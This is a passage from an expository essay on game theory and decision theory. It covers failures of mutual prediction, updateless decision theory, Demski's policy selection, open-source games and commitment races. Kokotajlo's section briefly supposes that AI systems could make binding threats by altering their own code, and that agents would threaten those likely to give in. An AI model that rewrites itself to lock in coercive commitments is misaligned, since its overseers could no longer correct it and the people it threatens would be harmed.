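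Alice may still notice that her model is failing. Suppose she is at level 2, allows for mistakes, and gives Bob a 10 per cent chance of showing Heads in each round. Her model then gives five Heads in a row a probability of one in 100,000. If that happens, ordinary Bayesian updating would only shift her belief among the models she already has, even if they are all wrong. She can use a separate check to decide when to stop relying on any of them. She could then toss her coin, which wins half the rounds on average whatever Bob's level is.

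Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, added a check of this kind to the interactive POMDP. Their agent compares the other player's behaviour with what its model predicts. If the mismatch is too large, it drops the model and switches to a policy that threatens the other player with a loss and no longer depends on guesses about them. They tested this in a repeated ultimatum game, in which a Sender proposes how to divide some money and a Receiver either accepts or leaves both with nothing, and in a zero-sum game in which only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies. In both games, the shallower agents were exploited less and the outcomes were more equal.

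An agent can therefore limit its losses without matching the other's depth, which weakens the case that Alice must keep up with Bob. But to do this she gives up on a best response, and Bob can presumably still gain something by staying close to what her model predicts. Alon and colleagues also assume that false beliefs come only from deception, not from a poor prior. Outside their games, a poor prior could set off the same alarm even when Bob is harmless.

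### Learning without levels

Alice could avoid choosing a level by starting with a broad prior over Bob's strategies and learning from his moves. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this works if each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategy the other is using. Players who best-respond to such beliefs come to predict each other accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues recount in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

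The grain can be very small, because the total prediction error has an upper bound proportional to the logarithm of one over the prior weight. Cutting the weight from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound. But the predictions become accurate only about what actually happens. In the ten rounds of Chicken, if Alice always swerves, she can predict the retaliator perfectly and never learn that he retaliates.

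A natural prior can easily lack the grain of truth. Suppose that in Matching Pennies each player believes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and considers all biases equally likely. After *n* rounds with *h* Heads, the forecast for Heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If Bob has shown six Heads in ten rounds, Alice gives Heads a probability of 7/12, or 58 per cent, and shows Heads to match him. If Alice has shown seven, Bob gives Heads a probability of 8/12, or 67 per cent, and shows Tails to avoid matching her. Alice has therefore given a probability of 58 per cent to a move Bob was certain not to make. Each player is sure that the other is tossing a coin, so neither prior gives any probability to the strategy the other is actually using.

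Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that the trouble is much more general. In many repeated games, if players optimise and their beliefs are diverse enough, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. A more general version, in Nachbar (2003), *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which *Econometrica* published in 2005, places three requirements on the strategies each player considers possible:

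- *Learnability*: if both players use strategies from these sets, their forecasts become accurate in almost all rounds.
- *Diversity*: the sets include simple variations. If Alice might follow some rule, for example, Bob might follow the same rule with Heads and Tails swapped.
- *Consistency*: each player's own set contains strategies as close as one likes to a best response to that player's beliefs.

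For a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all three. Nachbar's proof uses what he calls an "evil twin". For any deterministic strategy that Bob thinks Alice might use in Matching Pennies, diversity requires her to consider a Bob who works out what the strategy will do next and shows the opposite side. If she played the strategy against him and learned to predict him, she would foresee losing nearly every round, even though she could win by showing the side she expects from him. A best response must remain best after every history she thinks possible, including this one, so the strategy is not a best response. Nachbar extends the argument to strategies that randomise and to players who only approximately optimise.

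The twin needs almost no more computing power than Alice, since it makes the same calculation and reverses the answer. Limiting the players' memory does not help either. The strategies that depend only on the last *k* rounds form a diverse set, and so do the finite automata. If each player considers every automaton possible, and only automata, neither can get arbitrarily close to a best response with an automaton. This is compatible with the earlier result that every automaton has another automaton as a best response, because in that case Alice knew which automaton she faced.

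Beliefs can be consistent and learnable if they are narrow enough. If each player is certain that the other is tossing a fair coin, each may as well toss one too, and both beliefs are then correct. But this assumes that the players start in equilibrium, when learning was supposed to explain how they get there.

The theorem does not cover some games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cares little about the future can always defect, whatever she believes. In the version of Chicken used here, the proof applies only to players who are impatient enough. In Matching Pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, it applies however patient the players are.

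### When payoffs are private

Nachbar's theorem leaves open that some cleverly chosen, less diverse beliefs might work. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, ruled this out for certain games by assuming that the players do not know each other's payoffs. Their result holds for any initial beliefs, any way of learning and any degree of foresight.

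In their example, the players of Matching Pennies win snacks and drinks instead of money, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose the past rounds lead Alice to predict that Bob will show Tails. She wants to match him, so she shows Tails for certain. If Bob predicts well, he foresees this and shows Heads, which makes her prediction wrong. So both can predict well only if at least one of them is about to randomise.

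But a player who optimises will randomise only when both options have the same expected payoff. Suppose Bob thinks Alice will show Heads with probability 0.6. He values a win with Tails at *x*, a win with Heads at *y*, and a loss at 0. He is indifferent only if 0.6*x* = 0.4*y*, so *y* must be 1.5 times *x*. Ten rounds have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories, and each leads Bob to one forecast, so at most 1,048,576 values of *y*/*x* could make him indifferent after ten rounds. If *y*/*x* can vary continuously, the chance that it equals one of these values is zero. The same is true of Alice, so neither randomises, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

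Foster and Young credit the economist James Jordan with this argument as it applies to short-sighted players, and their theorem extends it to players who plan ahead. In the published version, they conclude that some forecast is substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

The players in this theorem have unlimited computing power, so a lack of it can't explain the failure. They fail to predict the next round, but their average play may still be quite regular. For example, when players of Matching Pennies forecast from past frequencies and best-respond to those forecasts, the long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium. An outside observer could describe their play fairly well even while the players kept misjudging each other.

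### Beliefs that already contain the best responses

Meulemans and colleagues explain that the obvious repair, adding Alice's best response to the strategies Bob considers possible, is circular. The addition changes Bob's beliefs and therefore his own best response, which may now be one that Alice has not considered. If she adds it, her best response changes too. The players need sets of strategies that already contain the best responses to beliefs about those sets.

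In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed such a set in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, using a hypothetical device called a *reflective oracle*. Given a program, a possible output and a number *p*, the device returns "yes" if the program's chance of producing that output is above *p*, and "no" if it is below. The program may itself query the device. If the chance is exactly *p*, or if the program never finishes, the device may return either answer at random.

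In Matching Pennies, suppose Alice asks the device whether Bob's chance of showing Heads is above 1/2, then shows Heads if the answer is yes and Tails if it is no. Bob asks the same about her and does the opposite. If his chance were above 1/2, she would show Heads for certain, so he would show Tails for certain, which is a contradiction. A chance below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. So both chances must be exactly 1/2, with the device answering at random. This is the equilibrium, and the programs no longer run each other in an endless loop. The evil twin can no longer predict Alice's move either, because when Bob asks what she will do, the answer is no better than a coin toss.

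The reflective oracle removes the inconsistency by assuming computing power that no computer has. If an ordinary program could do the oracle's job, it would solve the impossible sorting task described earlier by answering whether program *t*, given its own number, prints 0 with a chance above 1/2. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that computation can approximate their construction as closely as one likes, but this does not mean the approximation takes little computation.

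Meulemans and colleagues handle self-reference differently. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. Because one set of beliefs covers both players, an agent doesn't have to reason through successive levels of what each player thinks the other thinks. If these beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents' predictions become accurate and their play approaches what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.

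This can lead to different behaviour from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and she thinks he will make the same choice as her with probability *r*. Treating her own choice as evidence about his, she expects 3*r* from cooperating and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r* from defecting, so she cooperates if *r* is above 5/7. This reasoning is sound under *evidential decision theory* but not under *causal decision theory*, because her choice does not affect his and defecting still gets her more. Anyone who takes the causal view will not accept the embedded equilibrium as a solution to the original problem.

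To guarantee the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues give their ideal agent a prior over all computable universes, with more weight on simpler ones. They prove that there is a prediction method with which an agent can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same method. This again removes the inconsistency but not the computational burden, since the agent still has to weigh every computable universe and plan optimally across them, using its full history.

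### Learning only what happens

Perhaps players don't need to be able to learn everything they consider possible. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that play can approach equilibrium if the players can learn to predict optimal play. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, builds on Norman's result to study agents based on large language models. These agents do not reliably maximise expected payoff, so Kang has Alice draw one hypothesis about Bob at random from her current beliefs and best-respond to it. With payoffs between 0 and 1, she loses at most the probability that two independent draws differ. If she is 90 per cent sure of one hypothesis and gives 10 per cent to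 another, the bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. At 99 per cent, it is about 0.02. As her beliefs settle on one hypothesis, she approaches a best response, and Kang proves that play then approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The proof assumes that Alice considers a finite set of hypotheses about Bob's strategy, that the true one is among them, and that play eventually rules out every hypothesis under which a different response would be best. It also assumes that both players see all moves and that the game goes on forever. Finally, at least one player must have an action that earns no less than that player's minmax payoff after the other best-responds to it. Chicken meets this last condition, because if Alice goes Straight and Bob responds by swerving, she gets 5. Matching Pennies does not, so the theorem doesn't cover the game in which mutual prediction fails most clearly.

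Kang allows strategies with bounded memory, but the guarantee requires Bob's actual strategy to be on Alice's menu. If Bob is also learning, that strategy is his whole procedure for learning and responding. Putting it on Alice's menu brings back the circularity that Meulemans and colleagues describe, unless someone has chosen the two menus to fit each other.

Kang also tested the method by having Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open language model, play copies of itself in five repeated games. An agent that predicted only the next move could reach an equilibrium of the single round but generally could not sustain one that depended on future rewards, consistent with the theory. Alice had the same limitation when she faced the retaliator in Chicken with only a forecast of his next move.

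Kang's method is the only one of these replies that an ordinary computer can run as described. The program picks a label from the menu, simulates a few candidate responses to it and plays the best. This takes little computation when the menu is short, because a short menu excludes almost every possible Bob before the game begins.

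## The case for optimising over policies

So far, Alice has tried to work out what Bob will do and then find her best reply. People who favour optimising over policies would instead have her work out how things would go under each rule she could follow, including how others would react, and adopt the best rule. The advantage is easiest to see when a single agent faces a blackmailer.

### Refusing as a policy

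Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an AI that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who has its source code and can predict what it will do. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the virus is out, only a payment of $100 million from the AI can stop it. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

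After the release, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so an AI that picks its best action at that point will pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An AI whose policy is to refuse never faces the demand and loses nothing.

Refusing can still be the better policy even if the researcher makes mistakes. Suppose the researcher wrongly releases the virus against a refuser with probability *e*, and a release causes a loss of exactly $150 million. A refuser loses $150*e* million on average, while a payer loses $100 million every time. Refusing is better whenever *e* is below 2/3.

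Soares and Fallenstein use this case against causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. They use another against evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the world. In it, the AI faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal will happen and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on request. The researcher asks for the money and explains the scheme only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse.

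When the AI receives the request, paying is evidence that there is no scandal and refusing is evidence that there is one. Losing 100 million looks better than losing 150 million, so an evidential reasoner pays, although the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. Comparing the two policies in advance favours refusing.

| Policy | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
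| Pay if asked | No request, loses $150m | Request, pays $100m | $100.2m |
| Refuse if asked | Request, loses $150m | No request, loses nothing | $0.6m |

In both stories, the AI can find the better policy without knowing how the researcher makes predictions. It only needs to know how the researcher's behaviour depends on the AI's policy.

### Versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, or UDT, on LessWrong in 2009. In the original form, UDT 1.0, an agent that has made an observation considers each possible action. It uses its prior to work out how well its program would do if the program took that action whenever it made that observation. This is enough to make the agent pay in Soto's coin bet.

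UDT 1.0 considers each observation separately, which can fail when the best action in one situation depends on what the same program does in another. Suppose two copies of a program are in separate rooms. One sees a red light and the other a blue light, and each pushes a red or a blue button. Each earns $10 if they push different buttons and nothing otherwise. If the copy that sees red assigns equal probability to the program pushing either button on blue, both of its actions have an expected value of $5. If it breaks the tie alphabetically, it pushes blue. The other copy makes the same calculation and also pushes blue, so they earn nothing.

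Dai's revision the following year, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies. "Always red" and "always blue" earn nothing, while "push the colour you see" and "push the other colour" earn $10 each. These two tie, but any fixed tie-breaking rule gives both copies the same policy, and each copy carries out its own part.

UDT 2 is a less settled proposal. In UDT 1.1 a policy is a table that lists an action for every observation, whereas in UDT 2 it is a program that can do further calculation. The agent selects this program after only a limited amount of calculation.

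| Version | What the agent compares | What it judges by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | Actions, after an observation | Beliefs revised by the observation |
| UDT 1.0 | Actions, one observation at a time | The prior |
| UDT 1.1 | Complete tables of actions | The prior |
| UDT 2 | Programs that can go on thinking | A limited early calculation |

In many problems these methods give the same result. When Alice played a known tit-for-tat automaton, she could choose the best action in each state separately and still get the best overall policy. The methods give different results when something outside her depends directly on her policy, for example because a blackmailer has predicted it or a copy of her is following it.

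StrivingForLegibility gives a general reason to expect policy choice to do at least as well as ordinary updating. "Revise your beliefs after each observation and then take the best action" is itself a policy, so an agent that uses its prior to compare all policies will choose it unless another scores higher. A real search would cover only some policies, and the prior could be a poor guide to the results.

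### Facing a copy

The hope of avoiding the need to model the other agent's cognition is most plausible when that agent is a copy. If Alice tries to predict an exact copy of herself by running it, she falls into the same endless loop as in Matching Pennies, and making both of them more capable does not help.

Choosing a policy takes almost no work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, the policy "cooperate with a copy" earns Alice 3 and "defect against a copy" earns her 1, because the copy follows the same policy she does. She can compare these numbers without retracing any of the copy's reasoning.

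Causal decision theorists reject this argument, because Alice's choice does not affect the copy's. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the two choices are logically connected, since identical deterministic programs cannot choose differently. They also think it is prudent to cooperate with an opponent who makes the same choice only 90 per cent of the time. With the payoffs here, cooperating then yields 2.7 on average and defecting 1.4.

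Alice does need to know that she is facing a copy, or something close to one. This requires some knowledge of the other agent's cognition, but much less than a step-by-step account of it.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In all these cases, an agent with more computing power might try to win by predicting better. The thought experiment Agent Simulates Predictor shows how this can fail. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers an agent two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

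In the variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and learn what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one, whether the opaque box is full ($1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 rather than nothing). An agent that best-responds to the prediction therefore takes both boxes.

The predictor cannot run the agent's program in full, but it can prove that an agent of this kind will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent collects $1,000. A weaker agent that could not simulate the predictor and followed a policy of taking one box would have collected $1 million.

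The powerful agent predicts perfectly and replies as well as it can, much as Alice does when she provokes the retaliator and then correctly forecasts his revenge. It still fails, because how it acts on its predictions affects the behaviour it is predicting, and more modelling cannot change that. The other party's complexity is not the cause, since the predictor is the simpler of the two.

Abram Demski put the point in terms of timing in *Logical Time* (2018). Roughly, one fact comes earlier than another in logical time if the second depends on the first. An agent that tries to predict another is trying to be later, and two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be last. Demski remarked that trying to be later is not necessarily wise, because in games like Chicken an agent in some sense wants to be earlier.

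### Letting an early calculation choose

The weaker agent does well because it chooses before it knows what is in the box. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes a way to give a powerful agent the same advantage. The method relies on a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It works like a betting market in which the traders are programs with limited computing time and the price of each statement is its current probability. The inductor sets prices that no such trader can exploit without limit. For example, before it has worked out the billionth digit of π, it should give a probability of about 50 per cent to the digit being even. Later it should be almost certain whether the digit is even or odd.

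Demski's agent acts in four steps:

1. It runs the inductor for a short time.
2. It uses the resulting probabilities to estimate how well each policy on a list would do, and picks the best.
3. It runs the inductor for much longer.
4. It gives the later probabilities to the chosen policy, which picks an action.

In a run of *n* steps, the early stage takes *f*(*n*) steps, where the designer chooses the function *f*. Demski assumes that the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor runs the same inductor for longer than the agent's early stage but for less time than the whole run. The predictor can then reproduce the agent's choice of policy, and at the late stage the agent can see exactly what the predictor has done.

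At the early stage, the agent does not know whether the box is full, but it can see that policies of taking one box go together with full boxes, so it picks such a policy. When it later learns that the box is full, it follows the policy it has already chosen and leaves the $1,000 behind.

The agent can also adapt its policy to the predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time and earn nearly $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to that probability, the agent should always take one box, because each extra percentage point of one-boxing adds $10,000 to the opaque box and costs the agent only $10 from the other.

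Soto's bet has a similar solution when it depends on a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even, instead of a coin. The agent agrees to pay as long as the early stage is too short to work out the digit. If the agent already knows at the early stage that the digit goes against it, it sees no reason to pay.

In the second step, an agent that wrongly believes a $10 option is harmful might never take it, and so never find out. Demski therefore has the agent occasionally try a policy at random. He also lets the list of policies grow only slowly, because if the agent compares very many rough estimates, the policy with the highest one will probably be overestimated. The inductor's traders can learn to bet against such estimates, but only if the list grows slowly enough for them to keep up. Demski thought a suitable growth rate quite likely exists, but did not work it out.

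An agent using this method may still predict others. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski suggests a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than the other player does. The late stage of the inductor still has to forecast the other player, but the agent no longer chooses the best reply to that forecast, which in a single round is always to defect. If two NicerBots each add five percentage points, neither can settle below 100 per cent, because each keeps moving above the other. Demski notes that two NicerBots are not quite in equilibrium, because either could gain by cooperating slightly less than the other.

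### Demski's reservations

Demski called his own method "just a dirty trick", though one that solved more problems at once than any other he knew. His main complaint was that *f* has to make the early stage long enough for the agent to form sensible beliefs, but short enough that it has not yet learned the fact it is supposed to ignore. He could offer no principle for finding the right length. His results also describe only what happens as *n* grows without limit, and a slower *f* makes the agent take longer to reach good policies.

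In some problems the agent may already know too much when it begins. Demski imagines a creator who wants flowers planted, and who runs an agent only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would prefer not to plant them, but it would rather plant than never exist. If it selects its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it will plant. If its starting information includes sense data, it already knows that it exists and sees no reason to plant.

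A commenter on the post warned that an agent may hand over control to beings that do not exist if it ignores too much of what it knows, and may miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

Demski was fairly sure that no choice of *f* would solve a problem called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it in a random trial. At any other time the bridge is safe, and the agent would like to cross. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only in a random trial, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of *X*, then *X* is true" can also prove *X*. The agent concludes that crossing leads to an explosion and stays away for ever. A slower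 *f* only postpones this, because the early stage keeps growing and eventually finds the argument. Demski presented this as a sketch that he had not checked in detail.

He was also unhappy that the agent cannot reconsider. It may adopt a policy that is clever enough to look for better ones, but nothing guarantees this. StrivingForLegibility instead pictures an updateless agent as one that keeps looking for better policies for as long as it has time, scores them all by a fixed standard, and always acts on the best one so far.

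### A joint policy for two agents

Demski did not know what would happen when policy-selecting agents met each other, but expected the outcome to change a good deal if their early stages differed in length. StrivingForLegibility also thought that UDT had no satisfactory extension to several agents, and suggested one in the exchange with Soto and in *Delegative Decision Theory*, a sequence of LessWrong posts about what kinds of software people should allow to make decisions for them. One of the posts is titled *Best-Responding Is Not Always the Best Response*.

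The setting is usually an *open-source game*. As *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* defines it, each player leaves the choice to a program, and each program can read the source code of all the others. Alice's program would work as follows:

1. It ranks joint policies with a *social choice rule*, which combines the players' separate interests into one ranking for the group.
2. It checks whether Bob's program has a compatible rule and will do its part of the best joint policy.
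3. If so, it does Alice's part. StrivingForLegibility calls this agreement a *logical handshake*.
4. If not, it falls back on a policy that leaves Bob worse off than agreement would have done.

In Chicken, several natural rules favour the shared coin, which gives each driver 3. The coin maximises the total payoff, the smaller of the two payoffs and their product. Whether two programs would always use compatible rules is a separate problem.

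Once both drivers accept the coin, neither needs a threat to follow it. If Alice's instruction is to swerve, Bob is about to go Straight, so she gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going Straight. If her instruction is to go Straight, Bob is about to swerve, so she gets 5 by going Straight and 2 by swerving. Both have seen the coin, so she knows what Bob will do without needing a theory of how he thinks.

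A shared signal cannot do the same in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the signal is. The players need something to withhold from each other. *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) gives an example. Each player can put $100 into a machine, which pays $200 to the other player. Afterwards they divide $1,000 in an ultimatum game, with a fair coin deciding who makes the offer.

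If Alice makes the offer, she gives Bob $500 if he paid into the machine and $300 if he did not. Assuming Alice paid in, Bob ends up with $600 if he cooperated and $500 if he defected. If Bob makes the offer, Alice can demand the $200 his defection cost her. When both players follow this policy, each does best by cooperating and ends up with $600. This works because the second game has more than $200 to divide. Bob gains $100 by defecting, so Alice must be able to reduce his half by more than that.

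Joint policies could also make it easier to deal with many agents. If two of three players complete a handshake, they can act as a single player, and the third then faces one opponent with four combined moves instead of two opponents with two moves each. If all the players complete it, they only need to search for the best joint policy, though StrivingForLegibility concedes that this search might still be extremely difficult.

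### The fallback in Chicken

Suppose Alice's program offers the coin and finds that Bob's program always goes Straight. Her best response is to swerve, which gives her 1 and Bob 5. Bob would have got only 3 from the coin, so he has no reason to accept it.

StrivingForLegibility has Alice's program limit Bob's expected payoff to what he would have received from her preferred joint policy, minus a small penalty. Within that limit, the program does as well for Alice as it can. If she goes Straight with probability *s* while Bob always goes Straight, he gets 5(1 − *s*) and she gets 1 − *s*.

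| Alice's chance of going Straight | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (best response) | 1 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At *s* = 0.4, Bob does exactly as well as he would have done with the coin. A penalty of half a point brings *s* to 0.5, and Bob gets 2.5, which is less than he would have got by agreeing. Alice also does worse, getting 0.5 when she could have had 1, and the two of them crash half the time.

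Bob cannot exceed the limit by randomising. If he goes Straight less than three-quarters of the time, Alice's ordinary best response is to go Straight, which gives him a payoff of at most 1. If he goes Straight more often than that, she can hold him to 2.5 by going Straight up to half the time.

Alice can discourage Bob from always going Straight without knowing his exact payoffs. If they both follow the coin, Bob gets his favourite outcome half the time and swerves alone the other half. If he always goes Straight and Alice goes Straight half the time, he still gets his favourite outcome half the time, but he crashes the other half. The coin is therefore better for him as long as he would rather swerve than crash, as every player in Chicken would.

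A milder fallback that StrivingForLegibility also suggests, in which agents who fail to agree might play their part of a good Nash equilibrium, would not work. If Bob is sure to go Straight, the only equilibrium that fits his behaviour is the one in which Alice swerves, which is what he wants. Alice could instead play her part of the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise, and go Straight three times in four. Bob would then get 1.25 whatever he did, so she would not have to find out his policy after the handshake failed, but she would get only 0.25 if he always went Straight.

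Soto agreed that always best-responding is not the best way to behave, but asked why Alice would want to go Straight once she had learned that Bob was certain to. StrivingForLegibility answered that her choice of program is a move in the game. If she writes a program that always swerves when it sees that Bob will go Straight, Bob's best reply is to write one that always goes Straight and to make this as obvious as possible. If her program rewards agreement instead, his best reply is to agree. On this view, Alice can also safely look at Bob's program, because learning that he has committed to going Straight does not oblige her to swerve. StrivingForLegibility hoped this would remove the incentive for commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before learning what others have done.

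### The modelling that remains

With this program, Alice no longer has to track how Bob reached his choice or decide how many levels of belief to include. If Bob became a thousand times more intelligent but always went Straight, she would still go Straight half the time.

Alice still has to recognise Bob's policy. Her program must distinguish a Bob who will follow the coin from one who only appears willing to, and a Bob who always goes Straight from one who goes Straight half the time. She can't tell from a single move, and because of Rice's theorem she may not be able to tell from his source code either. StrivingForLegibility responds by asking for *legible* programs, meaning programs that other programs can reason about accurately. Bob then has a reason to write his program clearly, because a handshake with Alice's program gives him a payoff of 3. But this makes Alice's task easier only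 if Bob wants her to understand him.

Alice also needs to know that Bob responds to incentives. He must be able to find out what her program would do and care enough about his payoff to change his choice in response. If his steering has jammed, going Straight half the time lowers Alice's average payoff by half a point without affecting what Bob does.

Suppose a fraction *r* of the Bobs Alice might meet can read her program and respond to it, and the others go Straight whatever she does. If she always best-responds, the responsive Bobs exploit this by going Straight too, so she gets 1 against every Bob. If she uses the joint-policy program, the coin with the fallback, she gets 3 against the responsive Bobs and 0.5 against the others. Her average is then 0.5 + 2.5*r*, which is higher than 1 if *r* is above 1/5. Alice can do this calculation without following any Bob's reasoning, but she needs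 an estimate of *r*.

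## The case that policy choice only moves the difficulty

In the examples that favour policy choice, the other party reacts to Alice's policy. A blackmailer decides whether to threaten her, and a predictor decides whether to fill the box. Sceptics accept most of the benefits of policy choice in these examples. Their objection concerns cases where Bob chooses his policy in the same way as Alice and at the same time.

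### Two agents choosing blind

Demski made this argument in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), two years after proposing policy selection. An updateless agent has an advantage over one that updates and then best-responds, because it decides earlier in logical time. When both agents are updateless, neither decides first, so each has to choose a policy without seeing the other's. Demski thinks this is a bad way to coordinate.

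Choosing a policy is also more complicated than choosing an action. If Alice will see Bob's move before she makes her own, she has two actions but four policies: always Straight, always Swerve, copy him, or do the opposite. She can choose an action once she knows what Bob is about to do, but to compare the policies she needs to know how he would react to each. She also wants to settle on a policy early so that he has to take it as given, which leaves her less time to think and favours simple methods that he can predict. Demski concludes that two people trying to fix policies early are in much the same position as two people trying to choose actions late, except that they have more options and less time.

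Early beliefs may also be poor, because a logical inductor has essentially no guarantee about its probabilities after a short run. Alice could protect herself by choosing a policy of waiting, but only if her early beliefs reflect how unreliable they are.

Demski also objects that an agent that chooses before observing anything cannot tell which equilibrium it is in. Suppose the custom on a certain road is that drivers from the north go Straight and drivers from the south swerve. A driver can learn this custom by watching a few encounters, but Alice can't use what she learns if she fixed her moves beforehand. She could adopt the policy "watch, then follow the custom", but if Bob knows this, he has a reason to go Straight in the early encounters to establish a custom that suits him.

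In most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn from repeated play, real or imagined. Demski points out that repetition brings its own difficulty, because patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that give each of them more than the minmax payoff. This is the *folk theorem*, a standard result about repeated games. In Chicken, the players could settle into a pattern that gives each of them 1.1 a round, although the shared coin would give each of them 3.

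An updateless agent avoids all this when it deals with copies of itself, because the copies share a prior. In the two-room game with the coloured buttons, they also share a way of breaking ties. Two unrelated agents might break ties differently. If one adopts "push the colour you see" and the other adopts "push the other colour", both push the same button and earn nothing.

### What to let an action depend on

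Soto argues that even if Alice has plenty of time, she must choose whether to let her move depend on Bob's. Doing so gives him some control over her move, but if she ignores what he does, she crashes into any Bob who was never going to swerve. Soto holds that the same choice arises for every fact she might learn, including mathematical ones, and that no rule settles it independently of her beliefs.

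Alice's best policy depends on those beliefs. Suppose she thinks that Bob will react to her policy with probability *p*, and that otherwise he has already decided to go Straight. Committing to Straight is then worth 5*p* to her and replying to his move is worth 1, as before, so committing is better when *p* is above 1/5. If a crash gave her −10 instead of 0, *p* would have to be above 11/15, about 73 per cent. To choose a policy, she therefore has to estimate how drivers like Bob make decisions, instead of predicting his next move.

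Learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use would not solve her problem, Soto argues, because her way of deciding would either depend on what she had learned, in which case Bob could influence her through it, or be fixed in advance from her prior. The problem would be easy if she knew exactly when each fact would be useful. For example, someone who expects to be asked on a quiz show whether the trillionth digit of π is even could commit to working it out on the night, answering, and then forgetting it. But people can seldom list the uses of a fact before they learn it.

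This is why Soto puts so much emphasis on the limits of the prior. An agent that has thought about commitments for three seconds has little idea what it is overlooking. Thinking for longer helps, but the agent may then face others who have also thought for longer, and its old prior covers their behaviour no better.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo named the resulting contest in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver's best response is to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to throw their wheel out first, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

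Here, Alice commits "first" if Bob learns about her policy before fixing his own. If she commits on Monday and he commits on Friday, but he has learned nothing about her in between, her commitment has no effect on him. Kokotajlo's argument applies to agents that consider only the expected consequences of their options and ignore whether someone created those options by bullying them. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. For them, becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once.

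Alice can lose the race to commit just by thinking about Bob. If she concludes that he will probably go Straight, and she is the sort of agent that acts on such conclusions, she will swerve, and a Bob who can predict this will go Straight. She may therefore want to commit before she finishes reasoning about him. Suppose each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will react. Committing is then worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to each of them, and reacting is worth 1. Both commit and get 0, although each calculated correctly and thought a crash more likely than not.

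One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo answers that they would weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of committing early, and that this advantage would push them to commit sooner than is good for them as a group. He also expects AI systems to be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can, by altering their own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't make the threat binding. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is a big one, and he argues from incentives without measuring how often agents would race.

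Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised a forerunner of UDT called timeless decision theory, thinks that only foolish agents get into such races. Suppose he and another person are dividing $10, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, however early they committed to the demand. StrivingForLegibility's fallback in Chicken relies on the same idea.

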